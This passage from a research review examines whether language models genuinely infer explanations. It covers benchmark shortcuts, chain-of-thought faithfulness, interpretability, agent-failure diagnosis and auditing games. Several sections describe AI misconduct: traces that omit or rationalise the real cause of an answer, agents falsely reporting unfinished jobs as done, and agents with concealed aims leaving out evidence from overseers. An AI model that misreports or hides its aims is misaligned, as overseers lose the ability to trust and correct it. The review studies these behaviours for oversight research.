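The student then looked for the source of the habit inside the models, which process text in a series of layers. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could predict something about the answer as early as layer 8. But copying early-layer activity from one run of a model into another, a technique called activation patching, barely changed the answer. So the activity at layer 8 probably accompanies the answer without causing it, and the habit may be spread across many parts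 of the model.

This was the student's first study of a model's internals, and the results are only suggestive. Accuracies of 60 per cent on one-step puzzles and 40 per cent on two-step puzzles would also add up to 100, even if the mistakes had nothing to do with choosing the wrong level. The overlap makes that less likely for DeepSeek V3. The student also argues that a model has to reach felines before mammals, so one that succeeds only with mammals must be skipping the reasoning. But it could pass through felines and still answer "mammals" because it assumes the question calls for the most general statement.

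Even so, the habit would matter for benchmarks, because a model with it would get full marks on the InAbHyD puzzles whose answer is always about the top concept.

Models can also favour what is believable. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, tests models on 216 problems. Each problem gives a rule (for example, that everything in the bag was white) and an observation (that these balls are white). The model has to choose between "These balls were in the bag", "These balls were not in the bag" and "Neither is a good explanation". Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 47 per cent right when the rule fitted common sense and 35 per cent when the rule contradicted it (for example, that everything made in a sweet restaurant is spicy). The difference is only eight problems out of 66 and could be due to chance, but GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models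 also did worse with unbelievable rules.

GPT-4 had two more damaging habits. It never chose "neither", which was the right answer to half of the problems. When the rule or the observation contained "no" or "not", it chose the negative hypothesis 68 per cent of the time, although that was right only 17 per cent of the time. As a result, GPT-4 solved 25 of the 27 problems with a negative answer but only 42 per cent of the problems overall. Those 27 problems alone would have made it look very good at abduction.

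These are old models, and the researchers limited answers to ten tokens, so the models had no room to reason first. The habits also didn't always persist. With eight worked examples, Llama 3 70B improved from 37 to 75 per cent and did almost equally well with believable and unbelievable rules, but GPT-4 fell to 29 per cent.

### What the countermeasures can rule out

Researchers have several ways to make memory and shortcuts less useful, but each leaves something open:

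| Countermeasure | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Memory of facts about the subject | Practice with the same type of puzzle; fixed habits |
| Altered facts | Memory of the original answer, if the change makes a different answer right | Clues in the wording; fixed habits |
| Items newer than the training data | Memory of those items | Practice on similar items; clues; fixed habits |
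| Private items | Memory, for as long as the items stay private | Practice on similar items; clues; fixed habits |
| Consistency across variants | Lucky guesses; answers that depend on one particular wording | Habits that give the right answer to every variant |

The most direct way to check whether a model is relying on memory of a published mystery is to change the facts. A tester could rewrite the department store puzzle so that another suspect took the sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and Tanner was at the cash register. A model that still named Tanner would either be relying on memorized text or have missed the change. Changing only the names, as Gupta did, leaves the plot and the culprit's role intact.

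New items go out of date because each generation of models has a later training cutoff. *LiveClin* (2026) deals with this by regularly turning recent case reports into new questions. AI models help write and check the questions, which makes regular updates practical but could introduce new clues to the answers. *Artifacts or Abduction* recommends producing right and wrong options the same way, so that style doesn't distinguish them.

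Private test items stay useful longer, but testing a commercial model usually means sending them to a company's servers. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* compared models on 1,933 published radiology cases and then on brain scans that had never been public. The rankings were largely the same, but some models did worse on the private scans. So a public benchmark may be good enough for choosing the better model but less reliable for estimating how often that model will be right.

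The best recent example of a consistency test is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 families of four. Those in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as the names, clause order or picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. These models averaged 86 per cent when a family counted only if the model was right on all 16 tries, four for each question.

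Kelly and colleagues estimate this stricter score from the six tries. If a model gets c of the six right, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The score for the family is the product of these chances for its four questions. Suppose that a model makes a single mistake in its 24 answers. The question with the mistake gets 5 ÷ 15, so the whole family scores only 33 per cent.

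Under a rule this strict, a model's score can drop sharply even if the model doesn't rely on shortcuts. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of being right on each try would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time. The top models did much better than 61 per cent because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions.

Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the question families with any mistakes had mistakes on only one of the four questions. A model that lacked the skill would probably have failed several, so these models seem to have the skill but apply it unreliably. Memory usually wasn't the cause of the mistakes. An LLM judge attributed 73 per cent of wrong answers to misreading pictures and 8 per cent to accepting a false premise or answering a familiar version of the question, such as giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers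 had changed its key condition.

*Humanity's First Exam* contains very little abduction. None of its questions on inductive and probabilistic reasoning passed the quality checks, and only two families are about cause and effect. But its method would work well for testing explanation, as long as the right answer differs between variants. If "mammals" is right every time, a model that always says "mammals" will look perfectly consistent. Giving credit only when a model solves both a one-step puzzle and its two-step partner would cut that model's score from 50 per cent to zero.

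## Does the written reasoning show how the explanation was reached?

A right answer can come from memory, a clue in the wording or a fixed habit, and a model's reasoning trace may not show whether it did. A trace that goes through the evidence, rules out three suspects and names the fourth looks like inference to the best explanation. But the model might have chosen the fourth suspect first and then written the sort of argument that usually supports such a conclusion.

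In one AbductionBench puzzle, someone steals an autographed second base from a display case. GPT-5.6-Luna solved it twice. In one trace it accused Mary Thornton in the first sentence, then added that she had the keys, had gone back to the case, and was wearing a sweater big enough to hide the base. In the other it went through much the same evidence and accused her only at the end. Neither trace shows whether the model considered the evidence before it settled on Thornton, though the second looks more like detective work.

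### Right and wrong answers have similar traces

Salimi and colleagues looked for features of the traces that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A judge model split each trace into steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored them. These are the averages for Gemini-3.8-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.6-Luna, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Right answers | Wrong answers | Did the judge see the gold answer? |
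|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that helped | 0.72 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Share of steps that considered the right hypothesis | 0.36 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Share of the evidence used | 0.72 | 0.61 | No |
| How fully the model compared the candidates | 0.62 | 0.52 | No |
| Variety of the hypotheses | 0.59 | 0.70 | No |
| Share of steps that neither proved nor disproved a hypothesis | 0.55 | 0.61 | No |
| Reasoning from evidence to hypothesis | 0.70 | 0.69 | No |
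| Use of outside knowledge | 0.44 | 0.45 | No |
| How far into the trace the model's own answer first came up | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes, but the measure doesn't depend on it |

The form of the trace barely helps in spotting errors. Models reasoned from evidence to hypothesis roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right, and their final answer first appeared at the same point in the trace in both cases.

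The two largest differences are less informative than they look. Nearly any trace will discuss the answer it leads to, so it will discuss the gold answer when the model is right, but may not when the model rejected that answer or never thought of it. Similarly, a step that argues for the gold answer will usually count as helpful. Both differences would therefore appear even if models chose every answer in advance and wrote the trace to fit. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that these measures partly restate correctness. It would be more useful to know how often a model considers the strongest rival to its own answer.

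The differences in the use of evidence and the comparison of candidates don't have this problem. They are modest, about 0.1 each, and fit the idea that models do better when they use more of the evidence to compare explanations. But the difficulty of the case could also produce them, because a long and complicated case is harder to cover and to solve.

Salimi and colleagues also found that across all eight models, traces with wrong answers contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps. They call this the earliest sign of an eventual error. However, it can't be used as a warning at that point, because an early claim counts as a contradiction only if a later step conflicts with it. Traces with wrong answers also tend to be longer, so they have more later steps that could conflict with an early one, and length may explain part of the difference.

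### When the trace and the answer don't match

In one attempt to solve the department store murder, GPT-5.6-Luna noted when Justin Tanner came and went, and called him "a likely suspect". It wrote that security footage would help, then answered that the murderer was Ed Puckett, who had left the fitting room while the victim was still alive. Anyone who had read only the reasoning trace would have expected the model to name Tanner. Something other than the written reasoning must have produced the answer, perhaps chance, since the models' settings included some randomness.

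Salimi and colleagues present another case as the reverse, in which the model gives the right answer after incoherent reasoning. In the blowgun murder from MuSR, Gemini-3.8-Flash ended its trace by observing that nothing placed Homer at the studio, and then named Clara. The judge scored the observation about Homer as harmful, and Salimi and colleagues describe the answer as disconnected from the trace. But there were only two suspects, so ruling out Homer for lack of opportunity leaves Clara. If the judge often misses valid eliminations like this one, the scores in the table are less reliable than they look.

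Both traces also read like summaries. OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a condensed version of their models' built-in reasoning, so the summaries may have left out a step that connected the reasoning to the answer.

### Hints that change the answer

Most mismatches would be harder to see, because a model that writes a trace to fit its answer will usually make the two agree. Researchers get round this by planting a cause of their own. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its trace. Its faithfulness, the degree to which the trace reports what produced the answer, is then

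faithfulness = (switches where the model acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six types of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a trace's detail is not evidence that it is faithful.

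Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged hints that gave a user's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time, and hints that relied on consistency with an earlier answer 35.5 per cent of the time.

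The figures also differ between the reasoning traces and the final answers. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. That goes beyond the evidence, since a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the trace. But a user who reads only the answer will usually not find out about the hint.

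Deciding what counts as an acknowledgment is also hard. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. So a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider option B and find a good argument for it. If the model then chose B because of that argument, a trace containing only the argument would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a made-up justification, but an overseer would still want to know about the hint, because the model might never have produced the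 argument without it.

The test is becoming harder to run. Newer models follow wrong hints less often, which leaves fewer switches to score, and outsiders can see only a summary of many of these models' reasoning. The questions also test knowledge more than explanation, so we can't use the rates to estimate how often a model's diagnosis comes from something other than the symptoms it lists. The rates do show that a model can leave a cause of its answer out of a fluent and detailed trace.

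### Answers that come before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early in a reasoning trace a model's answer is settled. They trained a probe to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity partway through a trace. They also cut traces short and made the models answer. For comparison, another model read each partial trace and judged whether the text had reached an answer.

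On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the final answer from the start, well before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace, where zero means that the two rose together. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

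Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easy questions "performative", because the model keeps writing as if it hadn't decided. The word is a little harsh, since a doctor who recognises a disease at once may still go through the other possibilities to check. They also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe detected a large change of belief, which suggests that these aren't just habits of style. If explanation tasks follow the same pattern, traces will be least informative about textbook diagnoses, which a model can recognise immediately, and more informative about long cases.

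Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, went further and changed the decision. They studied two small models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. A probe that read the models' activity before the first word of reasoning was a good predictor of the decision, scoring above 90 per cent on a measure where guessing gets 50. The researchers then took the average activity before tool calls, subtracted the average before other responses, and added a multiple of the difference, v, to the model's activity, h:

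h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The strongest pushes reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the sign of α, while a push in an unrelated direction reversed none.

In one case, a user asked a model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool was a volume control. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the user wanted the song, that the function was a volume control, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100. Two LLM judges found that when the models' decisions were reversed, the models often argued for the new decision instead of resisting it.

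This is good evidence that a model can rationalise a decision whose cause never appears in its trace, but weaker evidence that models normally decide before they reason. The push continued while the model was writing, so it could have worked by distorting the reasoning itself. The probe may also have detected how obvious the right choice was from the question, rather than a decision the model had already made.

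### Changing the clue that the model calls decisive

A similar test for IBE would change the evidence instead of adding a hint:

1. The model explains a case and says which clue decided it.
2. The tester removes that clue, or changes it to favour a rival explanation, and asks again in a new conversation.
3. In another copy, the tester removes a clue that the model treated as unimportant.
4. The tester repeats each version many times and compares how often the model gives its original answer.

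Suppose a model accuses Tanner in 90 per cent of attempts when the clue its trace treated as unimportant is removed, and in 30 per cent when the clue its trace treated as decisive is removed. The 60-point difference suggests that the second clue mattered as much as the trace indicated. If the rate were 90 per cent in both versions, the second clue would have made no difference and the trace would be misleading.

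Removing a clue can be an unfair test when the remaining clues are sufficient. A patient with five signs of botulism probably still has botulism if the tester deletes one, even if that sign really was the most important to the model's answer. Reversing the clue is a stronger test, and a problem with stated probabilities is better still, because the tester can calculate how much the answer should change. In the wet pavement example, where rain and street cleaning are the only possibilities, the probability of cleaning is 82 per cent with dry roofs, 19 per cent with no information about the roofs, and about 1 per cent with wet roofs. If a model's written reasoning calls the dry roofs decisive, but the model still gives cleaning 80 per cent when the roofs aren't mentioned, the written reasoning is an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

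Testers can also edit the trace. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short and inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed, and that the effect varied substantially between tasks. Editing the trace shows whether the model relies on what it has written, and changing the evidence shows whether it relies on the clue it cites, but neither test shows how the model gets from the clue to the answer.

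### A diagnosis inside the model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, reached an explanation. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and had the model complete a sentence about the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name.

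To find out how the model reached its answer, the researchers built a replacement model that imitates it using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They worked out which features activated which others. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for other signs of preeclampsia, including the two most likely answers. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which would also explain some of the symptoms, were active at the same time.

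These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them on the original model by suppressing the preeclampsia features. The features for other signs of preeclampsia switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

Suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the model's answer, which suggests that they helped produce it. In the student's study of the "mammals" habit, by contrast, the early activity seems only to have accompanied the answer. With the features suppressed, the model asked a sensible question about the other diagnosis, whereas random damage might have produced nonsense. The preeclampsia features therefore seem to have worked as a candidate explanation, and the gallbladder features as a rival that could replace it.

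The model then wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, so in this case the written reason matched the internal one. But the part of its rationale that Lindsey and colleagues quote doesn't mention the gallbladder, so a reader wouldn't learn from it that the model had another hypothesis.

### How much can one case prove?

The preeclampsia features play at least part of the role that a disease variable plays in a Bayesian network, which is enough to refute the claim that nothing inside a language model ever does.

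The case doesn't show that the model compared the two diagnoses. It may have activated every disease associated with the symptoms and followed the strongest association. The pregnancy features contributed most to preeclampsia, followed by the blood pressure features. But pregnancy also makes gallstones more likely, so blood pressure should do more to distinguish the two diagnoses. The researchers suppressed a hypothesis but did not report changing the patient's findings. If the model was weighing the evidence, changing the patient's blood pressure to normal should weaken the preeclampsia features and, ideally, strengthen the gallbladder ones.

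Lindsey and colleagues also describe a less encouraging case, in which a man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. This is a good question because chest pain would help to distinguish a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart from heart failure. But the model's features for the blockage received only weak input from the listed symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the suggestion depended on how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. The model may simply have been biased toward a life-threatening condition.

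The preeclampsia case also doesn't show how often this happens. It used textbook symptoms, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts. They describe their examples as existence proofs and a biased sample. They also found that the model often seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

Salimi and colleagues wrote in their April 2026 survey that little research has explored how models perform abduction internally, and they listed as an open question how models represent and compare competing hypotheses. A technique used by Lindsey and colleagues could help. When a model was completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced its features for Texas with features for California, and it answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Researchers could do the same with diagnoses,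 replacing the features for one disease with those for another and checking whether the model's next question changes to fit the new disease. Doing this for a few hundred patients, including some whom the model misdiagnoses, would show whether the preeclampsia case is typical.

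## Can models explain the anomalies an overseer must act on?

People who oversee AI agents also have to explain odd observations, and they may want a model's help because an agent's records can be very long. Suppose a company asks an agent to email every customer whose contract has expired. The agent reports that it has finished, but 60 of the 200 customers never get an email. There are at least four explanations:

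| Explanation | What else one would expect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The mail program reported success for emails it had dropped. | The records show 200 attempts, and other users lose emails too. | Repair the program |
| The agent took "expired" to exclude customers in a 30-day grace period. | All 60 customers are in the grace period. | Reword the instruction |
| Training rewarded the agent for reporting finished jobs, so it stops early and reports success. | It does the same on unrelated jobs. | Retrain the agent |
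| The agent has a concealed aim that the missing emails serve. | The 60 customers have something in common that fits the aim. | Remove the agent's access and look for other damage |

A program that counted the emails would raise the same alarm in all four cases. The overseer can stop the agent without knowing which explanation is right, and often should. But if the mail program is at fault, the next agent will lose emails too, and retraining the first one will achieve nothing. So an overseer needs both detection and attribution, and in the Elenchos tests of altered formal systems, success at one did not guarantee success at the other.

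*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about a travel agent program that proposes a purchase over its budget. If the program had the correct limit, the fault is mainly its own. If it broke an accessibility rule that nobody had given it, the fault may lie with its builders. If two company databases have conflicting records of whether a parcel left the warehouse, the reviewer may have to record the cause as contested. A pass-or-fail score would not distinguish between these cases.

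### Finding faults in computer systems

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. One slow database can make ten other programs report errors, and engineers have to work out which component to repair, a task they call root-cause analysis. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on language models and system logs, the aim is to identify a suspected cause and justify the choice with evidence that operators can use.

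OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, contains 335 real failures and 68 gigabytes of data about them. The data include logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements such as memory use) and records of the path each request took through the system. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 11 per cent of the failures, even when it ran inside an agent built for the purpose. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues later tested six open models on OpenRCA and a second set of real data in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026). They sorted the models' reasoning failures into 16 types and found that some types predicted whether the final answer would be correct.

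OpenRCA gives the model a fixed set of files. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the model look for the evidence itself. They caused 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration websites, a shop with 11 small programs and a train-ticket service with 41. For each fault they recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned, so every model could investigate the same incident in its own way. In one case, the model learns only that payments are failing on the ticket site. It has to find out which programs the payment service depends on, pick the order service and read its logs, which show a database rejecting every write. The model then names the faulty component and the type of fault from lists of permitted answers, and scores only if both are right.

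### From 2 per cent to 72 per cent

AbductionBench includes 50 of these cases, and all eight models did poorly on them. Salimi and colleagues report scores of 10 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna, 4 per cent for Gemma-4-31B, 2 per cent for Qwen-3.5-27B and zero for the other four models.

Wang and colleagues got very different results under the same scoring rule. The eleven models they tested averaged 59 per cent on the shop and 49 per cent on the ticket site. GLM-5.1, an open model, scored highest on the shop, with 78 per cent, and GPT-5 scored highest on the ticket site, with 68 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B, which solved one case in 50 for AbductionBench, scored 72 per cent on the shop and 56 per cent on the ticket site.

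The difference is too large to be chance, so it must come from how the researchers ran the test. As in the interactive medical tests, the models in AbductionBench had little or no built-in reasoning. Wang and colleagues used a loop called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. AbductionBench also has its own instructions and answer format, and an LLM judge decides whether the fault type is right, which suggests that the models described the fault in their own words. Choosing from a list is easier, as the DDXPlus diagnoses showed. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so we don't know which matters most, but such models can clearly do better than 10 per cent.

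The software around the model also affects its score. When Wang and colleagues allowed up to 50 tool calls, GLM-5.1 scored 81 per cent on the shop and 55 per cent on the ticket site in the ReAct loop. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it scored 86 and 67 per cent. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so current systems may well do better.

The averages obscure how poorly models did on the ticket site's hard faults. GPT-5 solved 88 per cent of the easy faults there, 89 per cent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on the hard faults, solving 29 per cent. These faults are slowdowns, such as a network delay, that leave every program looking healthy and spread from one program to the next. Easy faults often come with an error message that points almost directly to the cause, whereas a slowdown has many possible causes with similar symptoms, so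 the hard cases are a better test of inference to the best explanation.

Models also often got only half of the diagnosis right. In about 18 per cent of the shop cases, GPT-5 named the right component but the wrong fault. On the ticket site, Qwen3.5-Plus named the right fault but the wrong component in about 15 per cent of cases. Many of the site's programs share one database, and when it fails, the errors appear in those programs' logs.

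### Right answers without all the evidence

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether a model had collected enough evidence to confirm its answer. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33 per cent of shop cases and 29 per cent of ticket cases, or nearly half of its correct answers.

In one shop case, a program's response time had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4,000. The code contained an instruction to wait three seconds, and the model correctly reported an artificial delay in the code without opening it. "Artificial delay" was on the list of permitted answers, so the model may have got the idea from there. An engineer without the list might have blamed heavy traffic.

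Wang and colleagues inspected 100 cases in which one of three models reached a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence. In 73, the model stopped at an informative error message without tracing the error to its source. In 22, it guessed while the evidence still fitted more than one fault. In the remaining 5, it had confirmed the cause by a valid route that the researchers hadn't listed.

Their standard is strict for a test of abduction, because people use abduction when they haven't observed the cause. If an error message is much more probable under one fault than under any other, a model can reasonably infer that fault. Correct guesses are more worrying, because the model may guess wrong next time and sound just as confident. An overseer also has good reason to want the cause confirmed before changing a live system. Codex improved evidence collection more than accuracy. GLM-5.1 collected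 complete evidence in 81 per cent of ticket cases with Codex, up from 38 per cent in the ReAct loop.

Models sometimes fail to explain an anomaly even when they have enough evidence. In *How Do LLMs Reason About Distributed Systems Logs?*, Georgiev, Hydher and colleagues gave models logs of up to 50,000 events and asked questions that a program can answer exactly, such as how many pairs of events could have happened in either order. GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code to find the answers and missed only eight out of 234. The same three models and two others then diagnosed 16 short logs from small wireless networks, 14 of which contained a planted fault. Each model fully diagnosed only four to eight of the 16.

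A full diagnosis had to name the fault, the affected devices and the starting time to within 15 seconds, so these scores understate the models' performance. For example, four of the five models recognised a routing loop and the devices in it but got the time wrong. The models identified the type of fault correctly in 8 to 11 of the 14 faulty logs. Still, the logs were short enough to read in full and needed little calculation, so most of the difficulty was in working out what was causing the network's behaviour.

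### Which step went wrong?

Researchers have also tested whether models can diagnose failed AI agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Who&When*, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 teams of agents that tried to answer questions with web browsers, files and code. Each failure has labels for the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error, with a written reason.

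Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the records and applying this definition. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

GPT-4o named the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time when it read the whole record at once, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first error it noticed, it found the decisive step 14.2 per cent of the time, hardly better than the roughly 12 per cent expected by chance. Two early reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not reliably better. On records of more than about 90 steps, every method found almost none of the decisive errors.

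These models are old, but Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide a newer test with GPT-5 in *AgentRx*. They collected 170 failed runs. For each run, they marked the first failure it never recovered from and assigned that failure one of nine causes, such as misreading a tool's output, inventing information, an incomplete request from the user, or a system failure. Three annotators agreed closely on the 30 runs they all labelled (mean kappa 0.89).

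Their diagnostic system, also called AgentRx, turns the agent's rules and tool descriptions into specific checks. In one run, a shopping assistant told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx recounted the options in the tool's output, found that the number was wrong and recorded the discrepancy. GPT-5 then made its diagnosis using a list of such discrepancies, a checklist of causes, or both.

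| Source of the failed runs | Runs | Median steps | Right step: GPT-5 alone (%) | Right step: with AgentRx (%) | Right cause: GPT-5 alone (%) | Right cause: with AgentRx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant | 39 | 36 | 29.9 | 42.7 | 30.8 | 47.0 |
| Cloud incident handler | 42 | 3 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
| Web and file assistant | 44 | 33 | 32.6 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 46.2 |
| Earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 | 46.7 | 59.3 |

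Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves on the older method from Who&When by an average of 75 per cent at finding the step. Compared with GPT-5 alone, the gain is only 2 to 13 percentage points, and the AgentRx columns show the best of several versions of the system for each measure. The high scores on cloud incidents are due in large part to the short runs, which usually have only about three steps to choose from.

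In each of the four groups, the most common cause accounts for about a third of the failures. Someone who always named that cause would be right on about 33 per cent of the shopping runs and 34 per cent of the web and file runs. GPT-5 alone did about as well, getting 31 and 36 per cent. AgentRx raised both of GPT-5's scores by more than ten points.

The missed causes matter more than the averages. In the shopping runs, the most common cause of failure (13 of 39) was that the agent lacked information it needed from the user. GPT-5 did not identify this cause in any of three attempts, either with the checklist alone or with the discrepancies added. With only the checklist, it tended to use "failed to follow instructions or the plan" as a catch-all. In a cloud incident, a query failed because the server was unreachable, but most of the recorded discrepancies concerned how the agent had made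 the query. An overseer who relied on such diagnoses might retrain an agent when she should have reworded the request or repaired a server.

### Symptoms, first guesses and combined causes

Some of the worst errors come from mistaking a consequence for the cause. In one AgentRx case, the agent leading a team wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded and planned the rest of the job around it. At step 51 a safety filter blocked the team, and AgentRx named the filter as the cause, though removing it would not have produced the file. Models tested on Cloud-OpsBench made the same kind of mistake when they blamed whichever program reported the most errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation" if someone blames the last visible error.

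Other investigations end too early. Wang and colleagues describe models that found one abnormal program and settled on it without checking another explanation. Models also failed to notice when something was missing, such as the logs of a program that had stopped running. A few models tested a connection using the wrong port number and mistook the resulting error for a symptom of the original fault. Someone could catch that mistake by running the same test on a part of the system known to be healthy, where it would also fail.

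These benchmarks provide much less evidence about combined causes, because most of their cases are set up to have a single answer. Each Cloud-OpsBench case has one planted fault, and so does each faulty log in Georgiev and colleagues' study. Who&When and AgentRx count one step as the answer. Yet Barke and colleagues' annotators found 295 separate failures in the 44 web and file runs, and 68 per cent of those runs had at least two. In the Elenchos results, models often found only some of the changes when several interacted, which gives some reason for concern.

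Which single step to blame can also be arguable. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right, so it can pick out an early mistake from which the agents had already recovered. In one case that Barke and colleagues found, the Who&When label marks an early failure as the cause, but the team recovered by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file location. A model that gave either answer would be marked wrong on one of the two benchmarks. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* sensibly lets reviewers record a primary cause and contributing ones instead.

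### How close are these tests to real oversight?

Some of the test material is realistic. The cloud incident runs in AgentRx come from an agent that handles recurring problems in production services, and OpenRCA uses real failures. But Who&When and AgentRx contain only failed runs, so the model doesn't have to detect that something went wrong. A monitor in a real company would read mostly normal runs and would need to avoid inventing faults in them. Georgiev and colleagues counted any fault reported on a healthy log as an error, but only two of their logs were healthy.

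Wang and colleagues also discarded 46 of 800 planned faults because they didn't produce stable or diagnosable symptoms. This makes the benchmark fair, but an overseer can't discard incidents that are hard to diagnose. The list of permitted answers also always includes the true cause, so the model never has to choose from a bad lot. In a real incident, nobody may have listed the cause, and the right conclusion may be that the evidence is not enough to identify it.

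How accurate a diagnosis needs to be depends on its use. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all three methods of reading the records identified the agent responsible for the most failures in one five-agent team, even though they were unreliable on single runs. A developer could use such a diagnosis to decide which agent to improve first. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether an agent should keep its access to customers' data, because that decision may depend on a single run.

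The tests also leave out the fourth explanation of the missing emails, a concealed aim. None of the nine causes in AgentRx is a concealed aim, and most of them describe what went wrong in a run without explaining why the agent was inclined to do it. If an agent reported sending emails it hadn't sent, "inventing information" would be the right label whether it had lost count or was lying. A broken database produces the same error messages whoever is reading them, but an agent writes part of the record that the overseer has to interpret. An agent with a concealed aim could therefore leave out the evidence that would distinguish that aim from a mistake.

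## Can models find out what is wrong with another model?

If the agent that missed 60 emails had a concealed aim, the overseer would have to investigate the agent itself, and she might never learn whether her conclusion was right. Researchers avoid this uncertainty with auditing games, in which they train a hidden property into a model, such as loyalty to one country, and usually train the model to deny it. Investigators question the model, and sometimes search its training data or examine its internal activity, then report what they think is wrong.

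An auditing game tests inference to the best explanation by asking an investigator to explain a model's odd behaviour without a list of possible causes. The gold answer is more reliable than in most abduction benchmarks because the researchers put the property behind the behaviour there themselves. But training can also produce flaws that nobody intended, and an investigator who correctly reported one of those would be marked wrong.

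### One cause behind 47 habits

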